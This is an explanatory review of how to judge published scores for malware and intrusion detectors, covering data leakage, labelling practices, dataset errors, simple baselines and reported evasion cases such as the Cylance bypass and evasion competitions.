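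The researchers first tested a published method that picks out the most uncertain new apps each month for analysts to label. Between 10% and 40% of the test apps in one dataset were leaked, as were between 10% and 30% in a newer one. On the newer dataset, with 50 labels a month, removing the leaked apps cut the method's F1 score from 79% to 57% and its lead over the best older method from 16 percentage points to less than 3. Removing apps also changes the share of malware, which affects F1, so the researchers checked balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless apps correctly passed. It fell from 85% to 72%. The method still outperformed the older ones, so its developers' main conclusion held.

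In the other case, removing the leaked apps changed the conclusion. Liu and colleagues built and compared a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, and a graph network, which analyses a map of the order in which an app's steps can run. They used 96,000 Google Play apps from 2018 to 2021, 6% of them malicious, and tested both detectors in eight successive time windows. In most windows, more than half of the test apps were leaked. The random forest had the better F1 score and balanced accuracy in all eight windows on the full tests, but the graph network was better in seven when the leaked apps were removed.

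The published percentages for the earliest window imply these counts:

| Malicious apps | Random forest caught | Graph network caught |
|---|---|---|
| 388 leaked | 379 (98%) | 344 (89%) |
| 92 others | 25 (27%) | 55 (60%) |
| All 480 | 404 (84%) | 399 (83%) |

A vendor selling the random forest could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 84%, although it caught barely a quarter of the unfamiliar malware.

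The comparison between the two detectors is less reliable. In this window, the graph network wrongly flagged about 170 of 7,520 harmless apps and the random forest flagged one, so the random forest might have caught more malware with a lower threshold. The random forest's figures are also inconsistent in six of the eight windows. In one, it missed 54 of 480 malicious apps in the full test, but 56 of the 109 that remained after the leaked apps were removed. A detector cannot miss more malware in part of a test than in the whole, so the model or its threshold must have changed between the two measurements. Only the two earliest windows show the reversal without this problem, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

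Liu and colleagues argue that the score without leaked apps matters more, because a product can catch known malware with signatures. To test this, they built detectors that looked up leaked apps among the training apps and used the model only for the rest. With this lookup, the graph network beat the random forest even on the full test. That supports their argument for layered products, but an ordinary signature could miss a new app that only shares an old one's permissions and functions. Catching such apps is useful too, so a vendor should report both scores.

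### How common these faults are

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten kinds of fault, and every paper had at least three. One of the 30 was the paper that introduced Drebin, on which Arp was the lead author.

The most common fault was data that did not represent the real problem, which affected 90% of the papers at least in part. In 73%, the developers used information that would not be available in practice, such as test data or files that would not yet exist. More than half of the papers used unsuitable performance measures, tested only in the laboratory or did not properly consider how attackers might target the detector itself. The papers discussed only 22% of the faults the reviewers found.

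The reviewers invited the papers' authors to respond, and 49 did. On average they agreed with 63% of the findings, so some are open to dispute. A fault doesn't always change a result much. Arp and colleagues measured the effect of faults in four research areas, including the one their app-store example comes from.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with three of the same authors, covers all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine faults. Leakage affected or probably affected 47 of the papers, or 65%. For 27 of these, the reviewers had no direct evidence but counted leakage as likely because, for example, the test data had been online before the model's training ended.

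Evertz and colleagues tested how much leakage could matter by training a model to find vulnerable code and adding test examples to its training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it almost in proportion. They then looked for leakage in seven existing models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 code functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from a well-known test set, and asked it to complete them. No model reproduced any of them. This is good evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but a model might still have learned something useful from text it cannot recite. The researchers recommend the safest approach, which is to test on data from after the model's training ended.

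The most common fault, which also affects commercial products, was describing the model too vaguely to identify its exact version. This occurred in 53 of the 72 papers. When Evertz and colleagues used different versions of GPT-4 to detect hateful posts, one caught 82% of them and another caught 41%. If a vendor's product relies on another company's language model, its detection rate could therefore change without the vendor altering anything.

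### Where the labels come from

Researchers who label files with VirusTotal choose how many of its roughly 70 engines must flag a file before it counts as malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues required four engines, Arp and colleagues required ten in their app-store experiment, and Kan and colleagues required 40 for Windows files. A higher threshold makes the labels more reliable but selects malware that is easier to detect.

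In TESSERACT, Pendlebury and colleagues left out files that only a few antivirus engines flagged, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo. These files are probably among the hardest to classify, so leaving them out makes even a carefully designed test easier and can inflate a detector's score. Arp and colleagues, three of whom also worked on TESSERACT, later advised against removing uncertain files from test data for a similar reason.

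Labels may also take longer to settle than the 20 or 30 days that Ceschin and colleagues mention. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a study that found they took about a year.

Agreement among engines is weaker evidence if vendors copy one another. In 2010, Kaspersky described an experiment in which it created 20 harmless files, made its own product flag ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within ten days, as many as 14 other vendors' products were flagging the same ten files. A tester who labelled files by counting engines would have classed these harmless files as malware and marked down any product that correctly let them through.

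In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring security companies to add their own scanner to its public service if they wanted to receive other engines' verdicts. New scanners also needed a certificate or an independent review. Contributors could still learn from one another, so the verdicts were still not independent. If a vendor trains its detector on VirusTotal verdicts and also uses them to label its test files, the score largely measures how often the detector agrees with its rivals, including on their shared mistakes.

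### EMBER and EMBER2024

EMBER was an early attempt to give researchers a common test. The security company Endgame released it in 2018 with descriptions and labels for about a million Windows files, and more than 600 papers have cited it. According to Kan and colleagues, its original evaluation used older files for training and newer ones for testing, and drew malicious and harmless files from the same periods. But its files are now old and cover only Windows.

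Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) worked with EMBER's creators to release its successor, *EMBER2024*. It describes 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 are for testing, and each week has the same number of files.

The new collection also has better safeguards against mislabeling. A file counts as malicious only if at least five engines with no known ties to each other flag it, so two products that license the same engine count only once. Outsiders still cannot rule out that vendors secretly copy each other's results. A file counts as harmless only if no engine flags it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared.

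On the ordinary test files, a basic detector caught 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. They also assembled a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus engine had flagged at first. In a test using these files, a summary measure based on precision fell from 0.997 to 0.572, partly because malware made up only 2% of this test, compared with half of the ordinary one. The chance that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on this mix. It fell from 99.7% to 95.4%, so the detector put the pair in the wrong order about 15 times as often.

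EMBER2024 still has some of these problems. It removes near-copies only within each week, so a test file may closely resemble a training file from an earlier week. Half of its files are malicious, which is probably far more than on most customers' computers, and it excludes files that were not clearly malicious or benign. The twelve-week test period is also short for measuring how a detector's accuracy declines over time. The challenge set covers all 64 weeks, including the training period, so the detector had often trained on files newer than the ones it was tested on. Its result on unfamiliar malware might have been worse with a strict split by date.

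### Questions for a vendor with private data

Vendors often have good reasons to keep their files private, since some come from customers. They can still answer questions about them:

- When did you stop adding training data, and when did each test file first appear? Ask for monthly scores from a detector that stayed unchanged during the test, and for the schedule on which customers receive updates.
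- How did you search for near-copies of training files, and what is the detection rate without them?
- Where did the malicious and harmless files come from, and do they cover the same months?
- How many malicious and harmless files were there, and how many of each did the product flag? With these four numbers, a buyer can recalculate precision for a more realistic share of malware.
- Which files did you use to set the threshold, and do customers get the same one?
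- Who labelled the files, and how long after they appeared? Ask whether the vendor's own engine had a vote, and how many files the vendor dropped as uncertain.
- If the product uses a language model, which exact version did you test, and when did its training data end?

An outsider can check some of the answers without seeing the files. EMBER2024's files could not be published, so the dataset provides their hashes and code for retrieving their VirusTotal records. A vendor could let an auditor pick test files at random and receive only their hashes. The auditor could then look up when each file on VirusTotal first appeared there and how many antivirus engines now flag it. Ordinary hashes can't identify near-copies, because changing a single byte of a file changes its hash completely. For that check, the vendor would have to supply similarity hashes, such as those Joyce and colleagues used,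 for both the test files and the training files.

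## Checking scores from intrusion-detection datasets

Researchers usually test network intrusion detectors on records of traffic instead of files. Most public datasets divide the traffic into flows. A flow summarises one connection between two computers, with figures such as its duration and the number and size of its packets. Each flow has a label marking it as harmless or part of an attack.

One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows. In a port scan, for example, an attacker tries many of a computer's numbered ports to find services that respond, and nearly every attempt becomes a flow. Corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset, contain about 159,000 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left only 7,695. A random split puts some flows from each attack in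 the training data and others in the test data, so the detector is tested only on attacks it was trained on. This is the same leakage that near-copies cause in malware tests, but on a much larger scale.

The number of flows also makes a test look larger than it is. The original CIC-IDS2017 has about 557,000 malicious flows, but 93% of them come from port scans and two types of denial-of-service attack (attempts to overload a server). A detector's overall score therefore depends mostly on how it handles those three kinds of attack.

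The traffic is usually simulated, because recordings of real networks contain private information and nobody can be sure which connections were malicious. Researchers build a small network, have scripts imitate its users and run known attack tools against it. A detector can then learn traces left by the simulation instead of the attack itself. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) found that models were unexpectedly good at spotting cross-site scripting in a related dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in the text sent to a website, but flow records don't include that text. Campos suspects that the models had learned quirks in the timing or size of the simulated traffic. If so, they would probably miss the same attack on a real network.

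### The DARPA and KDD Cup data

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and inserted attacks. The KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition, used a table of labelled connections derived from the 1998 traffic. Campos notes that researchers still widely cite this table despite its synthetic traffic, redundant records and uneven mix of classes.

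McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, criticised the DARPA evaluations in detail. The laboratory said that its harmless traffic resembled that of real bases, but it published no evidence that detectors would raise as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. Real networks carry plenty of odd but legitimate data, such as malformed packets and sudden floods caused by faulty software. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included such data.

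The simulated base also had very little network traffic. On the four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, supposedly for hundreds of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. More traffic of the same kind produces more false alarms, so the published number of false alarms per day may have been far too low for a real base.

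The attacks were unrealistic too. The data contained 64 probes, such as port scans, and 114 attempts by an ordinary user to gain full control of a machine, although probes were by far the most common attacks in practice. Nearly all the attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by having the detector watch only those, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

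Lincoln Laboratory also reported that the research systems outperformed a baseline it described as typical of commercial products, but it had not run any commercial product. According to McHugh, the laboratory had assumed that all commercial products relied on very simple text matching, although its own references described more sophisticated systems. He called this baseline a "straw man".

McHugh mainly complained that the evaluators had not shown their test to be realistic, which does not prove that its results were wrong. He acknowledged that he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation. Three members of Lincoln Laboratory and two researchers from the US standards institute NIST later wrote *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (Mell, Hu and colleagues, 2003), which stated that there was still no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way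 to test these systems.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal traffic, were so common in research and so rare in practice. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding attacks unlike any seen before. Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, because an analyst has to investigate each false alarm and a missed attack can do serious damage. An alarm that reports only that something is unusual gives staff little to act on. Sommer and Paxson considered the lack of suitable public data perhaps the greatest obstacle to evaluation.

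Detectors trained on labelled attacks avoid part of this problem because they look for specific kinds of attack. But a good score shows only that they recognise attacks similar to those in the training data, and how similar depends on the test data.

### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CIC-IDS2017 to overcome the weaknesses of older datasets. It covers five days of simulated traffic, with 14 types of attack. Many researchers took good scores on it as a sign that the data were sound, until Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the traffic itself in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021).

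"Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset: the CICIDS2017 Case Study" found that 25.9% of the dataset's flows were meaningless fragments. The program that divided the traffic into flows ended a flow as soon as one computer signalled that it had finished sending. A connection closes only when both computers have done so, so the last few packets became a separate flow with the same label. These fragments differed from one attack tool to another for reasons unrelated to the attack, so a model could match a fragment to its attack without learning anything about the attack.

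Many labels were also misleading. The dataset's creators had labelled flows by address and time, without checking whether anything malicious happened. Many flows labelled as attacks contained no data from the attacker. After Engelen and colleagues corrected the flows and set aside these failed attempts, password-guessing flows against websites fell from 1,507 to 151, and cross-site scripting flows from 652 to 27. They also concluded that the largest denial-of-service attack was ineffective because the tool behind it was obsolete and faulty.

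The researchers then trained a random forest on the original and the corrected data, using a random split each time. In the original data, it caught only 45% of the flows from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. It had learned to recognise failed connections, by the reset packets they produce, instead of botnet traffic. In the corrected data, it caught 99%. But the average F1 score, weighted by the number of flows in each class, was 0.99 both times, so anyone who saw only the average would have missed both the fault and the improvement.

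In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues reported many more errors in both the 2017 and 2018 datasets, including in how the attacks were run. They released a rebuilt version, which Campos used as the corrected 2017 data.

### Holding out whole attacks

Campos tested how much the near-perfect scores in the literature depend on random splits. The study used the original and corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017, along with CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, an Australian dataset from 2015. Campos first repeated the usual random split on the original CIC-IDS2017, with 70% of the flows for training and 30% for testing. A decision tree and a random forest, both with default settings, each separated attacks from harmless traffic with an F1 score of 0.997. Elmrabit and colleagues had reported almost the same scores in 2020.

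In the stricter test, Campos held out one whole attack at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the attack held out. The datasets don't say which flows belong to the same attack, so Campos sometimes had to group them by day. The strict tests used random forests and XGBoost, which also combines many decision trees. These are the best two-class results:

| Dataset | Split | Model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
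|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | random | decision tree | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | whole attacks | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 |
| Corrected 2017 data | whole attacks | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | whole attacks | random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

On the original 2017 data, the best model missed more than half of the malicious flows. Models that also had to name the type of attack did worse, with F1 scores of at most 0.506. One recognised 0.5% of the password-guessing flows.

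Campos attributes the drop from 0.997 to 0.596 mainly to leakage in the random split, but the two tests also used different sets of models. For the strict test, Campos tuned the models, limited the depth of their trees and removed some of the harmless training flows. The switch to XGBoost does not explain the drop, because the random forest was in both tests and its best score fell from 0.997 to 0.519. The other changes may have contributed.

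In the strict test, the detector also had the harder task of recognising a denial-of-service tool that was absent from its training data. Each of these tools in CIC-IDS2017 ran on only one day, so Campos grouped them into one class and held out each in turn. Campos did the same with password guessing against two different services. A detector could fail this test and still recognise a new attack that used a familiar tool.

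The results on UNSW-NB15 suggest that it matters whether a detector has seen an attack type before. Campos held out four parts of the dataset in turn, and each part contains every attack type, so the detector had always seen the types it was tested on. A random forest still reached a balanced accuracy of 99.3% at telling attacks from harmless traffic, so holding out whole blocks of data does not always ruin a two-class score. Its balanced accuracy was only 38.2% when it had to name the attack type.

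The corrected data also make leakage a less complete explanation. With whole attacks held out, the F1 score was 0.949 on the corrected data and 0.596 on the original, so much of the original drop seems to come from errors in the data. Leakage and these errors may be linked, because a model that has learned the fragments left by one tool will recognise more flows from that tool, which helps on a random split but not when the whole attack is held out. Campos didn't test this explanation, and the corrected version differs in other ways. For example, its class combining port scans with break-ins has three attacks instead of two, so the model may have had better examples to learn from. Campos also gives no random-split score for the corrected data, so it's unclear how much a random split would have inflated the result.

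Even a score of 0.949 would not be good enough for most networks, because the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, or roughly 3,000 false alarms per million harmless connections.

Campos then trained models on one year's dataset and tested them on the other's. The two contain similar attacks, run largely with the same tools, but on different networks. The last column is calculated from Campos's flow counts and shows the F1 score of a program that simply flags every flow:

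| Trained on | Tested on | Random forest | AdaBoost | XGBoost | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.381 | 0.73 |
| 2018 | 2017 | 0.459 | 0.430 | 0.274 | 0.33 |

Campos correctly concludes that the models transfer poorly, but the F1 scores alone are confusing. The random forest trained on 2017 data scored slightly higher on the 2018 data than the best model trained on the 2018 data itself, when whole attacks were held out of that model's training. Both scores look respectable mainly because 58% of the 2018 test flows were malicious, after Campos had removed most of the harmless ones to balance the data. The transferred random forest caught 68% of the malicious flows but also flagged about 11% of the harmless ones. Over 99% of the transferred XGBoost model's alarms were correct, but it caught less than a quarter of the malicious flows. When trained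 on 2018 data and tested on 2017 data, XGBoost scored lower than a program that flags everything.

### A list of familiar programs

Some intrusion detectors analyse what programs do on a computer instead of analysing network traffic. They link the recorded events into a graph, which an analyst can use to trace an attack back to its origin. Researchers have built increasingly complex neural networks to find attacks in these graphs.

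Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, compared three published systems, Velox, Orthrus and Magic, with their own model, Theseus. They used four datasets that DARPA collected in 2018 and tested every system on data from a later period than its training data. They set each system's threshold at the highest score it gave to any harmless process (a running program) in separate validation data.

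They also tried a method with no machine learning. It kept a list of the program names and file locations seen in training and flagged any process that was not on the list. At the chosen thresholds, the list had the best F1 score on all four datasets:

| Dataset | Attack processes the list caught | List's precision | F1: list | F1: best published system | F1: Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 1% | 43% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
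| FiveDirections | 4% | 0.3% | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 82% | 6% | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 60% | 18% | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The list is a poor detector. It missed nearly everything on two datasets, most of its alarms were false, and it would miss an attacker who used only familiar programs. Guerra and colleagues included it to check whether the test could show any benefit from learning. The test mostly could not show one on Cadets, FiveDirections and Trace.

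The zeros are partly due to the strict threshold. A system can rank attacks fairly high and still score zero if none of them passes the threshold. On Trace, Velox had an average F1 score of 0.162 with a much lower threshold, better than the list but with more false alarms. A system can also be useful without finding every malicious process, because one correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation. On Cadets, an average of 88% of Velox's alarms were correct, although it found very few of the attack processes.

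Theseus clearly outperformed the published systems only on Theia. Its F1 score there was slightly below the list's, but its precision was 61% against the list's 18%, and it raised far fewer false alarms. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.6 times its original value, the F1 score rose to 0.623, more than twice the list's. They found that threshold by trying several on the test data, so 0.623 is a score Theseus could achieve rather than one a user would have got.

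Guerra and colleagues suggest that Theia gives a complex model more to learn from. Its records contain values for 87% of the fields that describe programs, files and connections, compared with 24% to 53% in the other three datasets. In FiveDirections, only about 3% of processes have a recorded command line. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their attacks and ordinary activity, and four datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

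The advantage on Theia also depends on how Theseus was set up. On the other three datasets, but not on Theia, Theseus also used counts of the links between programs, files and connections. Adding those counts on Theia lowered its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless processes, from 0.551 to 0.312. That was still well above the best published system's 0.088, but its lead over Velox almost disappeared on a measure of how well it classified processes at the chosen threshold.

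### The simple-baseline test

A claim about a learned detector should come with the score of a much simpler method on the same test. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a good detector or an easy dataset. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) reported that even simple models such as decision trees could perfectly detect the malicious flows in CIC-IDS2017. If a vendor reports 99.9% on that dataset with a random split, the figure is almost no evidence that its neural network outperforms a simpler method.

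The right baseline depends on the claim. A program that flags everything shows how much of an F1 score comes from the share of malicious items. A small decision tree shows whether a few measurements can separate the classes, and a list of familiar names shows whether the attacks stand out only because they are new. The vendor should give the baseline the same training data as its product and choose its threshold in the same way. Any detector looks good against a baseline that nobody has tried to make work, such as the imaginary commercial product in the DARPA evaluation.

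A detector that ties with the baseline may still be useful, but this test cannot support a claim about its added value, so the vendor needs a harder test.

### What the datasets can say about commercial products

Neither Campos nor Guerra and colleagues ran a commercial detector. Guerra and colleagues came closest in a smaller test on two Windows computers, using activity records from Carbon Black, a commercial endpoint product. The list of familiar programs again had the best F1 score. But they gave the records to their own detectors and didn't evaluate Carbon Black's alarms, so the result doesn't measure how well that product detects attacks.

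In 1999, Shipley compared ten commercial detectors using 12 types of attack, but did not measure false alarms on ordinary traffic. McHugh described the product reviews of that period as generally superficial, with little detail about their methods, and noted that new product versions soon made the reviews outdated. Even a careful comparison from that time would be of little use in judging products on sale now.

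Running a current product on an academic dataset can be difficult. A product that inspects the contents of packets can't use a table of flow summaries. CIC-IDS2017 also includes the raw packets, but some older datasets may no longer have them. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024), which tested several intrusion detectors on public datasets, found that converting the data into the format each detector expected could introduce errors and distort the results. A poor score may therefore be due as much to the conversion as to the detector.

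Flow records in these datasets also differ from those on real networks. When a connection runs long, standard monitoring tools close its record after a set time and start a new one. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that the program used to generate CIC-IDS2017's flow records doesn't do this, even in its corrected version. A model trained on those records would have to work with records built differently in a customer's network.

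Academic datasets are still useful for checking the evidence behind vendor claims. If a vendor quotes a score on one of them, a buyer can ask which version of the data the vendor used, whether it held out whole attacks from training, which attack tools were new to the detector and what a simple baseline scored. The buyer should also ask for the detection rate on each attack, because good detection of one large attack can hide failures on all the small ones. Good answers would show that the vendor's method works on those simulated attacks, but not how much the product would detect on a customer's network. The false-alarm rate would probably be even less transferable, since it depends on that network's ordinary traffic. A weak result for a model trained by academics also doesn't show that a product with other layers, better data and regular updates is weak.

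## Judging published evasion results

The tests described so far use malware and attack traffic largely unaltered. In an evasion test, someone alters a malicious item until a detector stops flagging it, while keeping it harmful. One success refutes a claim that nobody can bypass a product. Checking a claim about how often evasion works requires a count, and testers can count in several ways.

Suppose a tester alters 200 malicious files, 180 of which the product flagged before the change. Of those 180, 150 still work afterward, and the product misses 60 of those 150. The evasion rate is 60 out of 150, or 40%. A stricter tester might divide by 180 and report 33%, since an attacker who breaks his own file has failed. A careless tester might also count the 20 files the product had already missed and 25 broken files it let through, and report 105 out of 200, or 52.5%.

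The evasion rate also depends on what the tester attacked and how much the tester knew. A result against one model may not hold for the whole product. A tester who has studied the model in detail will usually do better than an outsider, so such a test comes closer to the worst case. It may still be realistic, because criminals can buy the product too. A vendor's statement that it has fixed a weakness should also be checked, ideally by having someone else repeat the test.

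### Skylight and Cylance

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, published a way to make CylancePROTECT rate known malware as harmless. BlackBerry had bought Cylance earlier that year for $1.4 billion. Cylance said its model could predict attacks months or even years ahead.

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports success with all ten programs on a published list of the most common malware for May 2019, and with most of a larger set of 384 malicious files from online collections. Press reports gave different rates for the larger set. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* put it at "over 83%", while SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quoted the researchers' own "close to 90%". The rates differ because Skylight tested the same files twice. The first run produced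 the lower rate, which Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reported as about 84%. The second run used a stronger version of the alteration and got 340 of the 384 files (88.54%) past the model.

The model had detected nearly all of these files before the change. Vice reported that the average score on the model's scale, which runs from −1 (malicious) to 1 (harmless), rose from −0.92 to 0.63 after the first run. The high rate therefore doesn't come from files the model would have missed anyway.

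BlackBerry confirmed the weakness but disputed its extent. On 21 July, three days after publication, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) said that the bypass was not universal and affected one of the product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". Skylight had some evidence against this, because it had run altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance and no other part of the product stopped them. But it didn't say how many programs it ran or which protection settings were on. Integrity360, which sells BlackBerry's products, advised customers in its notice *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* to switch on two further protections in blocking mode. If these were off in Skylight's test, both sides could be right about what they observed.

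BlackBerry's response also used the phrase "limited circumstances", which is hard to accept given the company's own test results. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, reported that Cylance's internal tests had produced a successful bypass 50% of the time. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), it cited this alongside a reported rate of about 85% and concluded that an attacker would need little effort in either case. The note doesn't give the number or source of the files Cylance used, so readers can't tell why the two rates differ.

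### The fix and the missing retest

BlackBerry said its fix added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The company updated its cloud service by 21 July and promised new software for customers' computers within days.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the specific bypass and make similar ones harder to find. But it considered Cylance's reliance on particular details an example of a common failing in machine learning, and did not "expect an easy solution". It thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for manipulation. It inferred this from neural networks that researchers had fooled in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made manipulation equally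 easy.

Cylance told the centre that it had "fully remediated" the problem. On 7 September, Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, and that it had been unable to check Cylance's statement that the business edition was fixed. The public record of the case contains no independent retest of the product that most business customers used.

Skylight spoke to a journalist before publishing but did not tell Cylance. It told SearchSecurity that it did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability, and that its real subject was the idea of relying on AI alone. It withheld some details in July and gave Cylance the technical information afterwards. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure "completely irresponsible" and said it had cost Skylight credibility. The criticism is fair, and applies even more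 to September, when Skylight released the withheld details on the day it reported that home users were still exposed. But the lack of notice has little bearing on whether the result was correct, since BlackBerry confirmed the weakness within three days.

The result also did not refute everything Cylance had said about its model. A model can recognise malware written years after its training when the attackers paid no attention to the product, yet fail against someone who has studied the model and altered a file to evade it. A vendor that advertises prediction "years ahead" without mentioning this difference invites buyers to assume that its model also resists deliberate evasion.

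### Proofpoint's spam filter

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, records a weakness in Proofpoint Email Protection. The product revealed enough about its scoring for outsiders to build an approximate copy of one component, a machine-learning model, and the copy could help an attacker write emails that scored better. The entry supports a claim that the weakness existed, but it does not give the number of emails tested or delivered, so it cannot show how often the weakness would have let a malicious email through.

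Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) is more specific than BlackBerry's reply. The copied model was part of a spam engine and wasn't used to block malware. Its score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated itself in real time and separately for each recipient, which made it unsuitable for copying this way. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or "low", but acknowledged that all versions of Email Protection were affected. It recommended settings that would reveal less.

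If these statements are accurate, the entry is very weak evidence of how well Proofpoint protects against malware. But both the statements and the severity rating are the vendor's own description of its product. The most direct support for Proofpoint's reply would have been a test of emails written with the copy's help against the complete set of filters, but Proofpoint published no such test.

### The public evasion competitions

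Competitions remove some of these uncertainties because the organisers fix the files and the rules in advance. From 2019 to 2021, entrants in an annual contest tried to alter malicious Windows files so that machine-learning models would not flag them. The organisers ran the altered files in a sandbox to check that they still worked. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* sets out the first year's rules, with 50 files and three models that entrants could download and study.

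| Year | Models | People registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | about 70 | 11 beat at least one model; 2 reached the maximum score |
| 2020 | 3 | about 60 | 5 beat at least one model; one team beat all three with every file |
| 2021 | 6 | more than 120 | nobody beat all six with every file; the best entrants managed 25 to 32 files |

The first row comes from *Machine learning evasion contest*, an account by MRG Effitas, the test laboratory that helped to run the contest. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that during the last five days of the second year's contest, a software error made the system accept every altered file as working, even if it crashed. The organisers had already settled on a winner when they noticed, and the correction put another team first. In 2019, the system had also sometimes accepted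 broken files and rejected working ones. An evasion report that merely asserts that its files still worked therefore deserves some doubt, since even organisers with a purpose-built checking system got this wrong.

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) described the defence that won the 2020 contest, which combined several kinds of model and kept track of earlier queries. Of the altered files that the organisers had validated, 23% evaded it, compared with 58% and 94% for the other two models. Yet one team still got all 50 files past the winner. The 23% describes the average attempt in the contest, so it understates what the most successful attackers could do if they kept trying.

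The 2021 results show the same contrast in a more extreme form. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that the best models were evaded less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 submissions. But 0.2% of 90,000 is 180 successes, and if three entrants each got 30 files past a model, those successes would make up only 0.1% of the submissions. A vendor could cite such a contest to advertise that its product "resisted 99.8% of attacks", even though a patient attacker could get most of a small collection of malware past it. The rate per submission counts every failed attempt in the defender's favour, although failed attempts do an attacker little harm if nobody notices them. The rate is more informative when the product notices repeated attempts and blocks whoever makes them.

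The two leading attack teams in 2021 had also submitted defences, and the organisers said that knowing their own models gave them a slight edge, which most outsiders would lack. All the models had to keep their false-alarm rate below 1%, a lenient limit for daily use.

According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), the organisers dropped the malware tracks the following year, so the series ended before it could show a trend.

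### Results from 2025 and 2026

A newer competition tested Android detectors in 2025. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised it to compare detectors under realistic conditions, including deliberate evasion. In one track, the organisers altered working apps in ways that preserved what the apps did, without using knowledge of the detector. Entrants had trained on apps from 2017 to 2019, and the test used 1,250 malicious and 5,000 harmless apps from 2020 to 2022. Wizwand's *Malware Detection on ELSA-RAMD Track 2*, a public table of results, gives these rates:

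| Detector | Malware caught before alteration | Malware caught after alteration | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% | 1.0% |

Drebin, the detector that had partly learned to recognise app stores, caught 966 of the malicious apps before they were altered and 47 afterwards. DeepTrust, the winner, caught 979 before and 971 afterwards. SecSVM's developers had designed it to withstand manipulation, but it still missed nearly nine in ten altered apps. Evidently, a method described as "robust" still needs to be tested by someone other than its developers.

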